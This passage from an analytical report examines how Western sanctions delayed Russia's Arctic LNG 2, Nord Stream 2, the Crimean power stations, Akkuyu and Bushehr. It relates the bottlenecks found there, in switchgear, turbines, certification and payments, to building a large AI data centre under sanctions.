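From roughly November to June, ice closes the waters around the plant to all but Arc7 tankers, gas carriers with hulls and propulsion built to break thick ice. *Western sanctions on icebreakers stall Russia's Arctic LNG expansion*, a 2024 analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, reports that Novatek and its partners ordered 21 of them, 15 from the Zvezda shipyard in the Russian Far East and six from the South Korean yard now called Hanwha Ocean. Hanwha had already built Yamal LNG's 15 icebreaking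 tankers for about $320 million each, while Zvezda had never built one. Elcano attributes the choice of Zvezda to political pressure to build in Russia and a state subsidy that covered the extra cost.

Hanwha cancelled the contracts for three of its six ships when sanctions prevented Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, from paying for them. Hanwha finished the ships anyway and looked for other buyers, but hardly anyone else needs an icebreaking gas carrier. The other three were for Japan's Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, and sanctions blocked their delivery.

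Samsung stopped supporting the Zvezda shipyard in 2022. GTT, the French firm whose thin metal membranes line the ships' cargo tanks and hold the liquefied gas, later left too. The United States sanctioned the yard itself in February 2024. Five of its 15 ships were under construction by then, and Elcano considered the other ten nearly impossible to build.

Zvezda delivered the first ship, *Aleksey Kosygin*, in December 2025 and the second, *Konstantin Posyet*, in June 2026, more than two years late. With *Christophe de Margerie*, which moved from Yamal LNG, the project has three Arc7 tankers. Arctida's *Vulnerability of Arctic LNG 2* (2026), an analysis of ship movements and fleet data, estimates that the project needs at least 15. At Zvezda's recent pace of one ship every six months, reaching 15 would take another five to seven years.

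Even that pace may be optimistic. Bellona's *China keeps Arctic LNG 2 alive while Rosneft bets big on Vostok* (2026) says that only the first two ships received GTT's membranes, and that *Konstantin Posyet* is probably the last ship whose critical foreign parts arrived before sanctions. Arctida is more positive about Russian substitutes and credits locally made plywood insulation panels with speeding up the second ship. Zvezda was preparing the third ship, *Pyotr Stolypin*, for sea trials in September 2026. If its tanks hold LNG safely, Russia will have replaced one of the hardest parts to obtain.

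### Eight cargoes without a buyer

The foreign partners had agreed to buy the plant's gas, but force majeure suspended those contracts in December 2023. Production stopped in April 2024 and resumed in the summer, when ordinary tankers could reach the terminal. Between early August and 7 October, Novatek loaded eight cargoes onto "shadow fleet" ships, which carry sanctioned goods and have obscure owners.

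None of the eight found a buyer, even at a large discount, Humpert reported that October. More than a million cubic metres of LNG, or about 450,000 tonnes, stayed aboard tankers and two floating storage units. The storage units, *Saam* near Murmansk and *Koryak* off Kamchatka, are moored vessels where icebreaking tankers are meant to transfer their cargo to ordinary ones. With storage filling up and winter approaching, Novatek halted liquefaction on 11 October. Gas output had fallen to zero by November, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

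Russian oil had kept flowing under sanctions, but the project failed to sell its LNG because LNG needs scarcer ships and can be unloaded only at specialised terminals. Elcano points out that the world had about 7,500 oil tankers but only 772 LNG carriers, most of them owned by firms that depend on Western banks and insurers. Outsiders can easily watch the terminals, so a buyer of sanctioned LNG has little chance of hiding the purchase.

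Novatek resumed loading in the summer of 2025. gCaptain reported that by late August it had loaded 13 cargoes in a year, and no foreign terminal had accepted any of them.

### China starts buying

On 28 August 2025 the tanker *Arctic Mulan* docked at Beihai in southern China, at a terminal run by state pipeline company PipeChina. Anne-Sophie Corbeau, an energy researcher at Columbia University, said China and Russia were "testing the waters" in Pipeline & Gas Journal's *First Arctic LNG 2 cargo arrives in China ahead of Putin-Xi talks*. She suggested that other buyers could take a lack of reaction from Washington as a signal that the gas was safe to buy.

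The US government responded only with a warning. The State Department said in September that doing business with the project carried a "significant sanctions risk", S&P Global reported, but more cargoes still arrived.

Reuters' *Russia's Novatek gives deep discounts to sell sanctioned Arctic LNG to Chinese* (2025) links the first sale to a price cut. The price cut can't be the whole explanation, since large discounts had attracted no buyers in 2024. The political risk had probably fallen as well. gCaptain noted at the time that American and Russian officials had been discussing easing energy sanctions alongside the Ukraine peace talks.

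China also limited its exposure by sending every cargo to one terminal, Beihai, which it has in effect set aside for the trade. The Moscow Times describes Beihai as having few international connections, which gives foreign governments less to threaten. It may now have even fewer. A source at a European utility told S&P Global that sellers vet the ports where their gas will be unloaded, and that Beihai's operator had failed that vetting by accepting a sanctioned cargo. By July 2026 Arctic LNG 2 had supplied more than 90% of the LNG that Beihai had received since the deliveries began, according to S&P Global's *Russian LNG gains traction in China as Arctic LNG 2 deliveries increase* (2026).

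Beihai had received 19 cargoes from Arctic LNG 2 by early December 2025 and 41 cargoes, totalling 2.6 million tonnes, by 22 June 2026. At the average cargo size, that is about 1.2 million tonnes in 2025 and 1.4 million in the first half of 2026. Deliveries then sped up. *Expanding Russian tanker fleet exports more Arctic LNG to China* (Staalesen, 2026) cites a Reuters count of 31 cargoes and 2.3 million tonnes for 2026 up to late August. S&P Global's total of 2.8 million tonnes from the first delivery to the end of July is hard to reconcile with that count unless August was exceptionally busy, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

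The late-August count implies about 3.5 million tonnes a year, which is 18% of the plant's design capacity and 35% of the 9.9 million tonnes its installed equipment could produce.

### Winter voyages and an older fleet

Exports depend heavily on the season. In December 2025 the ordinary tanker *Buran* tried to reach the plant in a convoy with two nuclear icebreakers. Arctida reports that the tanker gave up after four attempts because the ice could have crushed its hull. It loaded at the *Saam* storage unit instead on 25 December and took its cargo to Beihai through the Suez Canal. UNN's *Russia delivered first LNG shipment from Russian Arctic LNG 2 to China* describes this as the first delivery of 2026.

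One ship, *Christophe de Margerie*, was filling *Saam* at the time. On 5 January 2026 it was about to take its third cargo since 20 December, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Keeps Sanctioned Arctic LNG Exports Alive With Icebreaker* (2026). A cargo every eight days is about half of what Train 1 makes at full capacity. The ship probably could not keep up that pace as the ice thickened. Arctida estimates that even three icebreaking tankers can move only 20–30% of the train's capacity in winter. *Aleksey Kosygin*, which was supposed to manage ice two metres thick on its own, needed a nuclear icebreaker on its first voyage that January.

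Novatek made up part of the shortage with second-hand ships. At least 18 tankers served the project by August 2026, Staalesen reports, and the latest purchases were about 20 years old. S&P Global's analysts counted seven additions since February, more than they had expected. Fifteen of the 18 are ordinary carriers, which collect gas from the storage units in winter and can reach the plant in summer.

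Long voyages use up much of this extra capacity. The Northern Sea Route to China takes 20 to 25 days, against 40 to 45 through Suez, according to Kommersant's *По Севморпути в Азию за июнь—ноябрь отправили 4,45 млн тонн СПГ* (2026). A tanker on the Suez route therefore delivers about half as much gas in a year. The Suez route is also dangerous. A drone attack in the Mediterranean destroyed one of the project's tankers, *Arctic Metagaz*, in March 2026.

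Between June and November 2026 the project sent 1.54 million tonnes east along the northern route, up from 0.87 million in the same months of 2025. Kommersant reports that Sovcomflot plans trial voyages on that route for February to April 2027. Two tankers got through in an earlier attempt in January 2021, but one lost one of its three propulsion units and had to go into dock.

China has also been preparing a second terminal, at Longkou on its north-eastern coast. Reuters' *China Lines Up Second LNG Terminal for Sanctioned Russian Cargoes, Sources Say* (2026) gives Longkou a capacity of 5 million tonnes a year and Beihai 6 million. Together they could take slightly more than the plant can make today. Longkou is about 2,000 nautical miles closer than Beihai for ships coming from the Arctic, according to High North News. An industry executive expected the terminal to be ready before October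 2026, but no sanctioned delivery there appears to have been reported yet.

### The discount and the revenue lost

The first cargo sold for $3 to $4 less than the Asian benchmark price of about $11 per million British thermal units (mmBtu). Later cargoes sold at 30–40% off. Reuters' sources put the price of a cargo at $28 million to $32 million, when its market value was over $44 million. S&P Global gave the same range in August 2026, a year after the first sale, so the discount does not seem to have shrunk as buyers became used to the trade.

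A tonne of LNG contains about 52 mmBtu, so the 2026 pace of 3.5 million tonnes a year is about 182 million mmBtu, which would be worth $2 billion at $11 per mmBtu. A discount of 30–40% comes to $0.6–0.8 billion a year. Cargo prices give the same result. The 31 cargoes by late August are a pace of about 48 a year, and the discount took $12 million to $16 million off the price of each.

Gas prices rose sharply in 2026 as conflict in the Middle East cut supplies from Qatar. The benchmark was $16.52 on 3 July (S&P Global, 2026). The loss rises with both price and volume, and S&P Global's analysts expect the project to sell 7.24 million tonnes in 2027.

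| Benchmark price | Yearly loss at 3.5m tonnes (2026 pace) | Yearly loss at 7.24m tonnes (2027 forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| $11 per mmBtu | $0.6–0.8bn | $1.2–1.7bn |
| $16.50 per mmBtu | $0.9–1.2bn | $1.9–2.5bn |

At the 2026 pace, the discount costs between 3% and 6% of the plant's original $21.3 billion budget every year. The upper figures may be too high, because the original partners would have bought much of the gas under long-term contracts, probably for less than the peak price of 2026. On the other hand, the benchmark is for delivered gas, and the table leaves out the extra cost of Novatek's roundabout shipping, which Novatek has to pay out of what it receives from the buyer.

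High gas prices have hidden much of the damage from selling at a discount. With the market price at $16.50, a 35% discount leaves $10.70, almost the full price a year earlier. S&P Global's Tianshi Huang warned that Chinese buyers would have less reason to take Russian gas if Qatari supplies recovered.

### Did the sanctions fail?

One reading is that the American threat held back sales only while buyers believed it, and that the sanctions failed once China chose to buy. Tatiana Mitrova of Columbia University told S&P Global in July 2026 that the Trump administration had left the trade alone for nearly a year and evidently did not want to put more pressure on the project. In the same article, another analyst, Irina Mironova, saw an early sign of "two parallel LNG ecosystems", much like the separate fleet that carries Russian oil.

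The other reading is that the sanctions imposed a lasting loss, through discounts, long voyages and dependence on one customer. China remains the only known buyer, although Russia has also offered sanctioned gas to South Asia. Filip Rudnik of the Polish think tank OSW said in July that without Chinese buyers the project would presumably ship nothing. China imports nearly 70 million tonnes of LNG a year, and at the current pace Arctic LNG 2 supplies about 5% of that. China could stop buying without much trouble, so Novatek has to price its gas low enough to keep it as a customer.

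The sales figures fit the second reading better, though the discount is the smaller part of the loss. Novatek sells about 6.4 million tonnes a year less than its installed trains could make. At $11 per mmBtu, that gas would bring in $3.7 billion, roughly five times the cost of the discount. Bellona considers the lack of icebreaking tankers the main limit on exports. That shortage dates from 2022, when foreign shipbuilders and suppliers withdrew, and China's decision to buy the gas did not bring them back. Still, most of the unsold gas is in the ground and Novatek can sell it later, but it can't recover money lost to the discount. If sales reach 7.24 million tonnes in 2027, the shortfall will more than halve and the discount will account for more of the loss.

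An AI cluster would avoid the shipping problem, and its operator might not need to sell the output at all.

### The American and British measures of autumn 2026

On 18 September 2026 President Trump signed the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act, which had passed the Senate by 86 votes to 11 and the House by 262 to 159. The act gave him 30 days to review whether anyone met its criteria for sanctions, one of which is holding a controlling or majority interest in Yamal LNG. Novatek, which now owns 60% of Yamal LNG, meets that criterion (Humpert, 2026, *U.S. Sanctions Law Puts Russia's Arctic Yamal LNG Fleet in Crosshairs*). The act also allows the president to sanction foreign ships that carry Russian energy, but does not require him to.

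Lawyers disagree about how binding the Novatek clause is, according to *US sanctions law could disrupt Yamal LNG and EU Russian gas trade* (Humpert, 2026). Some think the president must impose sanctions once he finds that a company meets the criteria, while others think the final decision remains his. Even on the stricter view, he can waive the sanctions by certifying to Congress that the waiver serves the national interest.

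The clause would have little direct effect on Arctic LNG 2, which is already under heavy sanctions. Yamal LNG has far more to lose, because Canadian, Greek and Japanese companies run most of its icebreaking tankers, only one major European yard, in Denmark, still services them, and the plant sells most of its gas in Europe at full price. Full sanctions on Novatek could drive all of these companies away and cut off income that might otherwise pay for Arctic LNG 2.

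The 30 days ran out on 18 October, and Washington does not appear to have announced sanctions on Novatek or a waiver since. On 27 October, Russian deputy prime minister Alexander Novak said that the two countries were discussing joint LNG projects in the Arctic, Kommersant reported. A month after the deadline, EconoTimes' *Russia's Novatek Names Yevgeny Nagorny to Lead Exploration Unit* (2026) still mentioned only the 2014 restrictions on Novatek itself. Novatek's head, Leonid Mikhelson, said the same day that the company would keep supplying Europe until the EU's ban took effect, according to Kommersant.

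Britain acted faster, putting sanctions on five LNG carriers on 1 October, including all three of Zvezda's icebreaking tankers (Humpert, *UK Sanctions Five LNG Carriers in New Russia Package*, 2026). One of the three, *Pyotr Stolypin*, had not yet entered service. The measures bar the ships from British ports and restrict maritime services to them. Britain also froze the assets of Novatek's trading arm in Singapore, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. On 12 November it added 11 companies and nine more ships (Mr. Sanctions, *November 12, 2026*, 2026). One of the companies was NIPIGAS, a main contractor for Arctic LNG 2.

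These listings probably have a limited effect on ships that already sail without Western insurance and never call at British ports. Britain's ban on maritime and insurance services for Russian LNG exports, due to start on 1 January 2027, matters more for Yamal LNG, which still uses Western-run ships.

The EU's ban on Russian LNG takes full effect on the same day. *Russian tremble ahead of EU ban* (Staalesen, 2026) reports that European countries may import as much as 15 million tonnes in 2026, and that Novatek's new contracts with Turkey and Vietnam are far too small to replace those sales. Mikhelson expects much of the gas to go to China. Yamal LNG would then compete with Arctic LNG 2 for icebreakers, tankers and Chinese customers, who could use the extra supply to demand larger discounts.

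## Nord Stream 2, the Crimean power stations and the Akkuyu reactor

Arctic LNG 2 lost contractors, lenders, turbines, tankers and customers within about two years, so the effect of any one loss is hard to isolate. Three other Russian projects are easier to analyze: the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, two power stations in Crimea and the Akkuyu nuclear plant in Turkey. Each had a state-owned company behind it and money set aside, but the lack of one or two suppliers delayed it.

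### Nord Stream 2 and the missing pipe-layer

Nord Stream 2 consists of two pipes, each about 1,230 kilometres long, on the Baltic seabed between Russia and Germany. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, owned the project through a Swiss subsidiary and was to pay half of the €9.5 billion cost. Five European energy companies, including Shell and Germany's Uniper, had agreed to finance the rest. Gazprom planned to finish by the end of 2019.

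Nord Stream 2's first delay came from permitting rather than sanctions. The route crosses Danish waters, and Denmark took two and a half years to approve it, until 30 October 2019. By December the Swiss-based contractor Allseas had laid about 94% of the pipe, with roughly 160 kilometres left. Its largest ship could lay several kilometres a day, so Allseas would probably have finished by about February 2020, a month or two behind plan.

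On 20 December 2019 President Trump signed a law that imposed sanctions on anyone providing ships to lay the Nord Stream 2 pipeline. Two American senators had already written to warn Allseas's chief executive that his company faced ruin if it carried on. Allseas stopped work almost at once and never returned.

Very few ships can lay large pipes at sea, and Western companies own most of them. Russia's one suitable ship, *Akademik Cherskiy*, was on the Pacific coast. It left in February 2020, sailed around Africa and reached Germany in May, but still needed a refit. A Russian barge, *Fortuna*, was closer, but it holds its position with anchors, and Denmark had expected ships that use thrusters. Denmark agreed to allow anchors in July 2020. *Fortuna* laid its first pipe in German waters that December and started on the Danish stretch in February 2021.

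The two vessels finished in September 2021. They had laid an average of about three-quarters of a kilometre of pipe a day since February, far less than Allseas could lay. Losing one contractor therefore delayed the pipeline by about 19 months. Nobody laid pipe for roughly twelve of those months, and slower ships and a winter break account for the rest.

### One certificate that Gazprom could replace and one that it could not

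In January 2021 Congress extended the sanctions to companies that insured the pipe-laying, upgraded the ships or certified the pipeline. The Norwegian company DNV GL, which had been checking the pipe and its welds against an international safety standard, withdrew within days. Zurich Insurance also withdrew. In February the State Department listed 18 companies, most of them insurers, that had withdrawn from the project or promised to.

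These departures seem to have caused little delay. Each pipe was full of gas about four months after laying ended, about as long as the first pipe of Nord Stream 1 took in 2011. Gazprom's subsidiary must have found another inspector or persuaded the Danish authorities to accept other evidence. A Russian insurer, or Gazprom itself, presumably took on the risk that the Western insurers had dropped. The Biden administration also eased the pressure in May 2021 by waiving sanctions on the pipeline company, because it wanted better relations with Germany.

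Gazprom could not replace the legal certificate that Nord Stream 2 needed. EU law requires the operator of a gas pipeline to be independent of the company that sells the gas in it, and only the German regulator could certify the independence of Nord Stream 2's operator. The regulator suspended its review in November 2021 and told the operator, a Swiss company, to set up a German subsidiary first. On 22 February 2022, after Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz halted certification. The United States imposed sanctions on the operator the next day.

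Explosions ruptured one of Nord Stream 2's two pipes in September 2022, and neither has delivered gas to a customer. The pipeline's output share is therefore zero, but sanctions are not the main reason. They did delay completion until a few months before the invasion. If Allseas had finished in early 2020, the regulator would have had two years to rule, and the pipeline might have been running when the war began, although Germany might have shut it down anyway.

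### The turbines that went to Crimea

Crimea got most of its electricity from mainland Ukraine when Russia annexed it in 2014. The Russian government ordered two gas-fired power stations there, Balaklava near Sevastopol and Tavrida near Simferopol, with a combined capacity of 940 megawatts. The EU had banned the supply of energy equipment to the peninsula, and Russian factories could not make a reliable gas turbine of the right size. Russia's own large turbine broke down during tests in December 2017.

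The state-owned builder Technopromexport bought four turbines in 2015 from a joint venture in St Petersburg that was 65% owned by the German company Siemens. The contract was for a power station at Taman, on the Russian mainland just across the water from Crimea. In July 2017 Reuters reported that two of the turbines had reached Crimea, and Siemens soon confirmed that all four were there. Siemens said Technopromexport had broken a written promise not to move them. Technopromexport said it had bought the turbines on the secondary market and had them modified in Russia.

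Siemens sued in Moscow to get the turbines back and offered to refund the price. The court ruled against it in December 2017, and its appeals failed. The EU had sanctioned Technopromexport and several Russian officials in August 2017, and the United States followed in January 2018. The penalties came after the equipment had arrived, as they did for the Wison yard that built the power modules for Arctic LNG 2.

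The stations were due to start in late 2017. Their first units entered service in October 2018, and both stations reached full capacity in March 2019, so they were about a year late. That is close to the normal overrun, since Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 36% average for fossil-fuel power stations would add about eleven months to a plan of two and a half years. But the builders spent much of the time before July 2017 finding turbines, and then had to commission them without the maker's engineers. The dates alone are consistent with sanctions causing anything from none of the delay to nearly all of it.

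The scheme to send Siemens turbines to Crimea worked because they were already in Russia when Siemens learned their destination, and a Russian court made the final decision on who could keep them. In response, Siemens temporarily stopped supplying power equipment to Russian state-controlled customers and tightened its terms for others.

### Running turbines without the maker

Siemens refused to service the Crimean turbines. A gas turbine needs regular inspections, and the blades in its hottest section wear out after roughly 25,000 to 33,000 hours. A turbine that started in October 2018 and ran almost constantly would have needed new blades between mid-2021 and mid-2022. There is little reliable public information about who has done this work in Crimea, what it cost or how often the units have stopped.

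The stations kept supplying the peninsula, which suggests that Russian engineers found parts or refurbished the old ones. This was easier because the St Petersburg joint venture had assembled the turbines and employed people who knew them. The Russian power company Inter RAO later took over Siemens' stake in the venture. A buyer whose country has never built or repaired the product would find it much harder to keep it running.

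Nord Stream 1 is a less clear example from 2022. Its compressor station used Siemens turbines, and Canadian sanctions prevented the return of one that was being overhauled in Montreal. Gazprom cut the flow to 40% of capacity in June and blamed the missing turbine. Canada granted an exemption in July and the turbine reached Germany, but Gazprom refused to accept it and cut the flow again. The German government called the repairs a pretext, and Gazprom's refusal makes that hard to dispute. Sanctions can deprive an operator of a machine when the only workshop that can repair it is abroad, but the operator's own claims about the damage from sanctions are weak evidence.

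### Akkuyu and the frozen payments

Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, will have four Russian pressurised-water reactors with a combined capacity of 4,800 megawatts. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is paying for and building the plant, which it will own and run, so it earns nothing from it until a reactor starts. Turkey has promised to buy 70% of the electricity from the first two reactors and 30% from the others for 15 years, at 12.35 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to OSW's *Turkey’s nuclear power plant* (2025).

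Rosatom sent its money to Turkey in dollars, through American banks. To Vima's *Moscow has $2 billion stuck at JPMorgan*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in 2022 Russia's Gazprombank, not then under sanctions, agreed to lend the Akkuyu plant about $9 billion. American investigators believe that the Bank of Russia, which was under sanctions, secretly supplied the money, and that Moscow also wanted to hold dollars abroad for other purposes. About $3 billion passed through Citigroup that summer and a little over $2 billion through JPMorgan. The Justice Department then had JPMorgan block the next $2 billion.

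Prosecutors prepared to seize the money in 2024, but the White House stopped them because it didn't want to anger Turkey. *Rosatom 2025* (Nikitin and Gorchakov, 2026), a study for Bellona, dates the freeze to 2024 as well. The Journal's sequence of events suggests the freeze happened in 2022, and the study may have used the date of the planned seizure.

The frozen $2 billion is only about 8% of the plant's estimated cost of $24–25 billion. Banks that had no legal obligation to stop payments did wider damage. Energy Connects' *Russia, Turkey Discuss Gas Swap to Pay for Nuclear Plant* reported in early 2025 that payments were repeatedly late because foreign banks feared American penalties, although neither Rosatom nor the project was under sanctions. The delays had worsened since the United States tightened its rules in June 2024.

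By May 2025 the Akkuyu project was about $7 billion short, according to Turkish press reports cited by Nikitin and Gorchakov. Rosatom's subsidiary spent the money it had on the first reactor, and work on the other three slowed. In July workers who had gone months without pay protested at the site, and police used tear gas and water cannon on them. Rosatom blamed "unfriendly countries". Sanctions contributed to the shortfall, but so did a dispute between Russia and Turkey over tax incentives.

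The two governments found a way to pay for the plant without moving money across a border. Turkey owes Russia large sums every month for natural gas, and the Turkish state energy company BOTAŞ pays some of that money directly into the account of the plant's operating company in Ankara. President Erdoğan said in September 2025 that this mechanism had passed its tests. In December Turkey's energy minister announced $9 billion of new Russian financing, more than enough to cover the reported gap. Rosatom has also considered issuing bonds in Chinese yuan and selling up to 49% of the plant. World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026) reports that talks with investors were still under way in November 2026.

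American policy could still disrupt the payments. A U.S. Treasury licence permits energy dealings with several large Russian banks on projects begun before 21 November 2024, but it expires on 18 December 2026, according to Samanyolu Haber's *AB yaptırımlarının aksine Washington’dan Rus Enerji işlemlerine muafiyet* (2026). The article does not name Akkuyu, so it is unclear how much the plant relies on the licence.

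### Akkuyu's switchgear

The second shortage was of switchgear, the equipment outside the reactor that connects the plant to Turkey's 400-kilovolt grid. In 2020 Siemens Energy, by then a separate company from Siemens, agreed to supply it. Anton Dedusenko, who chairs Rosatom's Akkuyu subsidiary, said the plant could not distribute power without it even if everything else were ready (Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's 1st Akkuyu nuclear reactor readied for 2026 commissioning* (2025)).

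Siemens Energy had made the equipment, according to Rosatom, but could not ship it without a German export permit. *Germany's Siemens Energy in legal spat with Russia's Rosatom* (DW, 2025) quotes a company spokesman as saying that the company had waited a "long time" for one. Germany eventually granted the permit, so the delivery broke neither German export rules nor EU sanctions, but until then the official delay had blocked the shipment as a ban would have.

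By September 2024, Rosatom had ordered Chinese substitutes for the Siemens switchgear at Akkuyu. Scholz promised the following month that the German equipment would come, but the Russians replied that it was too late. Turkey's energy minister said in Al-Monitor's *Turkey to ditch Siemens for China contractor to build nuclear plant* (2024) that they had already demolished the building meant for the Siemens switchgear and were putting up another to fit the Chinese version. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Chinese specialists came to install it. Part of the new switchgear first took power from the Turkish grid in December 2025, at least fifteen months after the order.

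The same minister has given very different estimates of the delay. In September 2024 he spoke of a few months, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye's first nuclear plant delayed by withheld Siemens parts* (2024). The following summer, www1.ru's *Replaced "Germans" with China* (2025) reported his estimate as a year and a half. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said in August 2025 that commissioning had slipped by three to four months, but did not say which earlier date he was counting from (Interfax, *Turkey close to commissioning first Akkuyu NPP reactor next year*, 2025). Replacing the switchgear took fifteen months or more, which fits the longest estimate. But the plant could not have used the switchgear on time anyway, because other parts were late too. Rosatom's *Akkuyu on the Homestretch* says that 42,000 items for the first reactor's control system arrived only in late October 2025.

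The turbines might have been a worse problem. Rosatom had chosen French-made turbines for Akkuyu, and the first arrived in 2021, before the invasion. Hibbs explains in *Turkey's Nuclear Turbines* that the American company General Electric then owned the business that makes them, and that its sale to the French utility EDF took until May 2024, partly because of the Russian orders. Three turbines had still not arrived that September. Hibbs thinks switching to a Russian or Chinese model is possible but would be expensive and slow.

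### How much of Akkuyu's delay came from sanctions

Rosatom poured the first concrete in April 2018 and aimed to start the first reactor in 2023, in time for the Turkish republic's centenary that October. The treaty between Russia and Turkey allowed seven years from the final permits, a deadline that passed in April 2025. At the end of June 2026, Likhachev planned to begin hot tests in July, running the plant's systems at working temperature without nuclear fuel, and to load the fuel in autumn (Hürriyet Daily News, *Akkuyu NPP’s Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026*, 2026).

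The hot tests had still not begun in mid-November. World Nuclear News reports that Likhachev then hoped to load fuel in December and deliver electricity in January or February 2027. On 1 December the Greek news site Madata gave similar dates. If Rosatom keeps to them, the first reactor will deliver electricity about 39 months after the centenary target and 21 months after the treaty deadline.

A delay this long is normal for a reactor, but Rosatom's own record suggests that sanctions caused some of it. Pressurised-water reactors overrun their schedules by 61% on average, or about 40 months on a plan of five and a half years, which could explain the delay without sanctions. But Rosatom's first reactor of this model abroad, at Astravets in Belarus, took seven years from first concrete to the grid, even though the builders dropped a reactor vessel and had to replace it. At the same pace, Akkuyu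 would have started in April 2025.

The comparison with Belarus is probably the better guide, since the builder and the design are the same, though it is only one case. It implies that about 18 of the 39 months would have been lost anyway, which leaves up to 21 for sanctions and other causes, including the pandemic and a change of main contractor in 2022. bne IntelliNews' *Russia’s Rosatom plans legal action over non-delivery of Siemens Energy parts* notes that the plant was well behind schedule before the trouble with Siemens Energy. Nobody has publicly blamed sanctions for the latest slip, from July to at least November 2026. Sanctions probably delayed the first reactor by 12 to 21 months.

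The official cost has risen by much less. Rosatom estimated $22 billion in 2018 and now says $24–25 billion, a 9–14% rise, below inflation over the same period. Rosatom has reason to keep the figure low, and three reactors are still far from complete. The estimate also leaves out the income postponed by the delay. At 90% output, Turkey's guaranteed purchases from the first reactor would bring in about $68 million a month, so a 21-month delay postpones roughly $1.4 billion. Nikitin and Gorchakov think Turkey is also using the delay to bargain for better terms, and that Rosatom may have lost its place as favourite to build a second plant at Sinop because of the delay.

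| Project | First output planned | First output achieved | Delay probably due to sanctions | Delay from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Stream 2 | End of 2019 | None; laying finished September 2021 | About 19 months, up to the end of laying | 1–2 months for the Danish permit; Germany then refused to let it open |
| Crimean power stations | Late 2017 | October 2018 | 0–12 months | 0–12 months |
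| Akkuyu, first reactor | 2023 | Expected January–February 2027 | 12–21 months | 18–27 months |

### The same gaps at a data centre

A gigawatt data centre needs the same kind of high-voltage switchgear as Akkuyu to connect to the grid, and none of its computers can run without it. If the $27 billion of computing hardware is already on site and loses its value evenly over five years, a one-year wait for switchgear would waste about $5.4 billion, more than the $3.2 billion cost of all the power equipment. The operator could delay its chip orders until the power was ready, but a buyer that depends on intermediaries may have to take chips when they are available.

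Much of this risk is avoidable. Rosatom lost time because it had to demolish a building designed around one supplier's equipment. An operator that expects sanctions can design for Chinese switchgear and transformers from the start, at little extra cost. Gas turbines are harder to replace, and the Crimean case suggests moving them to friendly territory before the seller has a reason to object. That works for a state whose courts will refuse to return the turbines, but a private body would need a host government willing to protect it.

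A data centre also depends on its host country for certification. It needs permission to connect to the grid, a fire inspection and usually a permit for its generators. If a private inspection firm withdraws, another can probably replace it, as happened with DNV GL. But no one else can grant approval if the grid operator or the licensing authority refuses, and a finished site can remain unused for as long as the refusal lasts. A state building on its own territory can issue these approvals itself.

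The biggest difference between a state and a private operator is probably in how they can make payments. Russia could pay Turkish contractors out of Turkey's gas bill because the two countries trade on a huge scale. A private body sells nothing comparable, so if its banks became too wary to handle its payments, it would have to pay suppliers through an intermediary and accept whatever fee that intermediary charged. Workers at Akkuyu went unpaid, which shows that payment problems can affect wages as well as chip purchases.

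## Iran's Bushehr reactor and enrichment programme

Before Akkuyu, the Russian company Atomstroyexport, now part of Rosatom, finished another reactor despite American opposition, at Bushehr on Iran's Persian Gulf coast. The reactor now runs but still depends on Russia. While Atomstroyexport worked there, Iran was also building plants to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that fuels reactors and bombs. Iran does this in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. It started with a foreign design and imported parts, then learned to make the centrifuges itself. The enrichment programme had become largely independent of foreign suppliers by the time Israel and the United States bombed it.

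### The German start and the search for a new builder

The shah's government hired the German company Kraftwerk Union to build two reactors of 1,196 megawatts each for $4.3 billion. Work began in August 1975, with completion planned for 1981. *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (Vaez and Sadjadpour, 2013), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that one reactor was 85% complete and the other was half built at the time of the 1979 revolution.

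Iran's new government itself stopped the work that July. It regarded the programme as a costly Western imposition on a country rich in oil, and Ayatollah Khomeini proposed storing wheat in the unfinished buildings. Kraftwerk Union then ended its contract. After the seizure of the American embassy, Western countries refused to deliver machinery that Iran had already bought. Iraqi aircraft bombed the site seven times between 1984 and 1988. German engineers estimated that repairs would cost $2.9 billion to $4.6 billion.

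Sanctions therefore had little to do with the first nine years of delay, but American opposition mattered a great deal afterwards. Iran decided in 1984 to revive the programme and looked abroad for a company to finish Bushehr. According to Vaez and Sadjadpour, the search failed because of American pressure. Russia, whose nuclear industry was nearly insolvent after the Soviet collapse, took an interest in 1992 and signed a contract in 1995, more than six years after the war ended.

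### The Russian completion

Russia planned to finish one reactor by 2001. The reactor first supplied the grid in September 2011, and Iran took control of the plant in September 2013, according to *Iran's Nuclear Milestones* (2025), a timeline from Iran Watch, an American research group that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. The Russian phase was about ten years late, and the project as a whole was 30 years late. The average overrun for pressurised-water reactors, 61%, would have added almost four years to a six-year plan, which leaves about six years of the Russian phase's delay unexplained.

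The delay was partly due to American pressure, which drove away suppliers. In February 1998 the Ukrainian manufacturer Turboatom abandoned a $45 million deal to supply turbines, and in April 2000 the Czech government banned its companies from selling parts to the plant, including the air conditioning. Russian factories could make substitutes for these. Bushehr also had problems unrelated to foreign pressure. A factory in St Petersburg began making the reactor vessel only in April 1999, four years after the contract, so the 2001 target date was never realistic.

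The half-finished German plant was also a burden. Russia had to fit its own reactor into buildings designed for a different one, which cost Iran an extra $140 million. The German companies had handed over about 80,000 pieces of equipment on the orders of a court of arbitration. Vaez and Sadjadpour report that Russian inspectors accepted some 47,000. Another 11,000 seemed to work but had no manuals or specifications, and the rest were useless. In February 2011, during final tests, German cooling pumps from the 1970s broke and sent metal shavings into the cooling water. Engineers had to unload all 163 fuel assemblies and clean the system. An AI cluster assembled from whatever accelerators intermediaries could find might have a milder version of this problem, because different chips need different software and cooling.

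Money and politics also caused delays. In 2007 Atomstroyexport slowed work and said Iran was behind on payments, which Iran denied. The UN sanctions that began in December 2006 exempted this type of reactor, so they can't account for much of the lost time. The pressure on suppliers probably explains less than half of the six unexplained years. It had a larger effect earlier, when it left Iran with only one willing builder, which was itself short of money.

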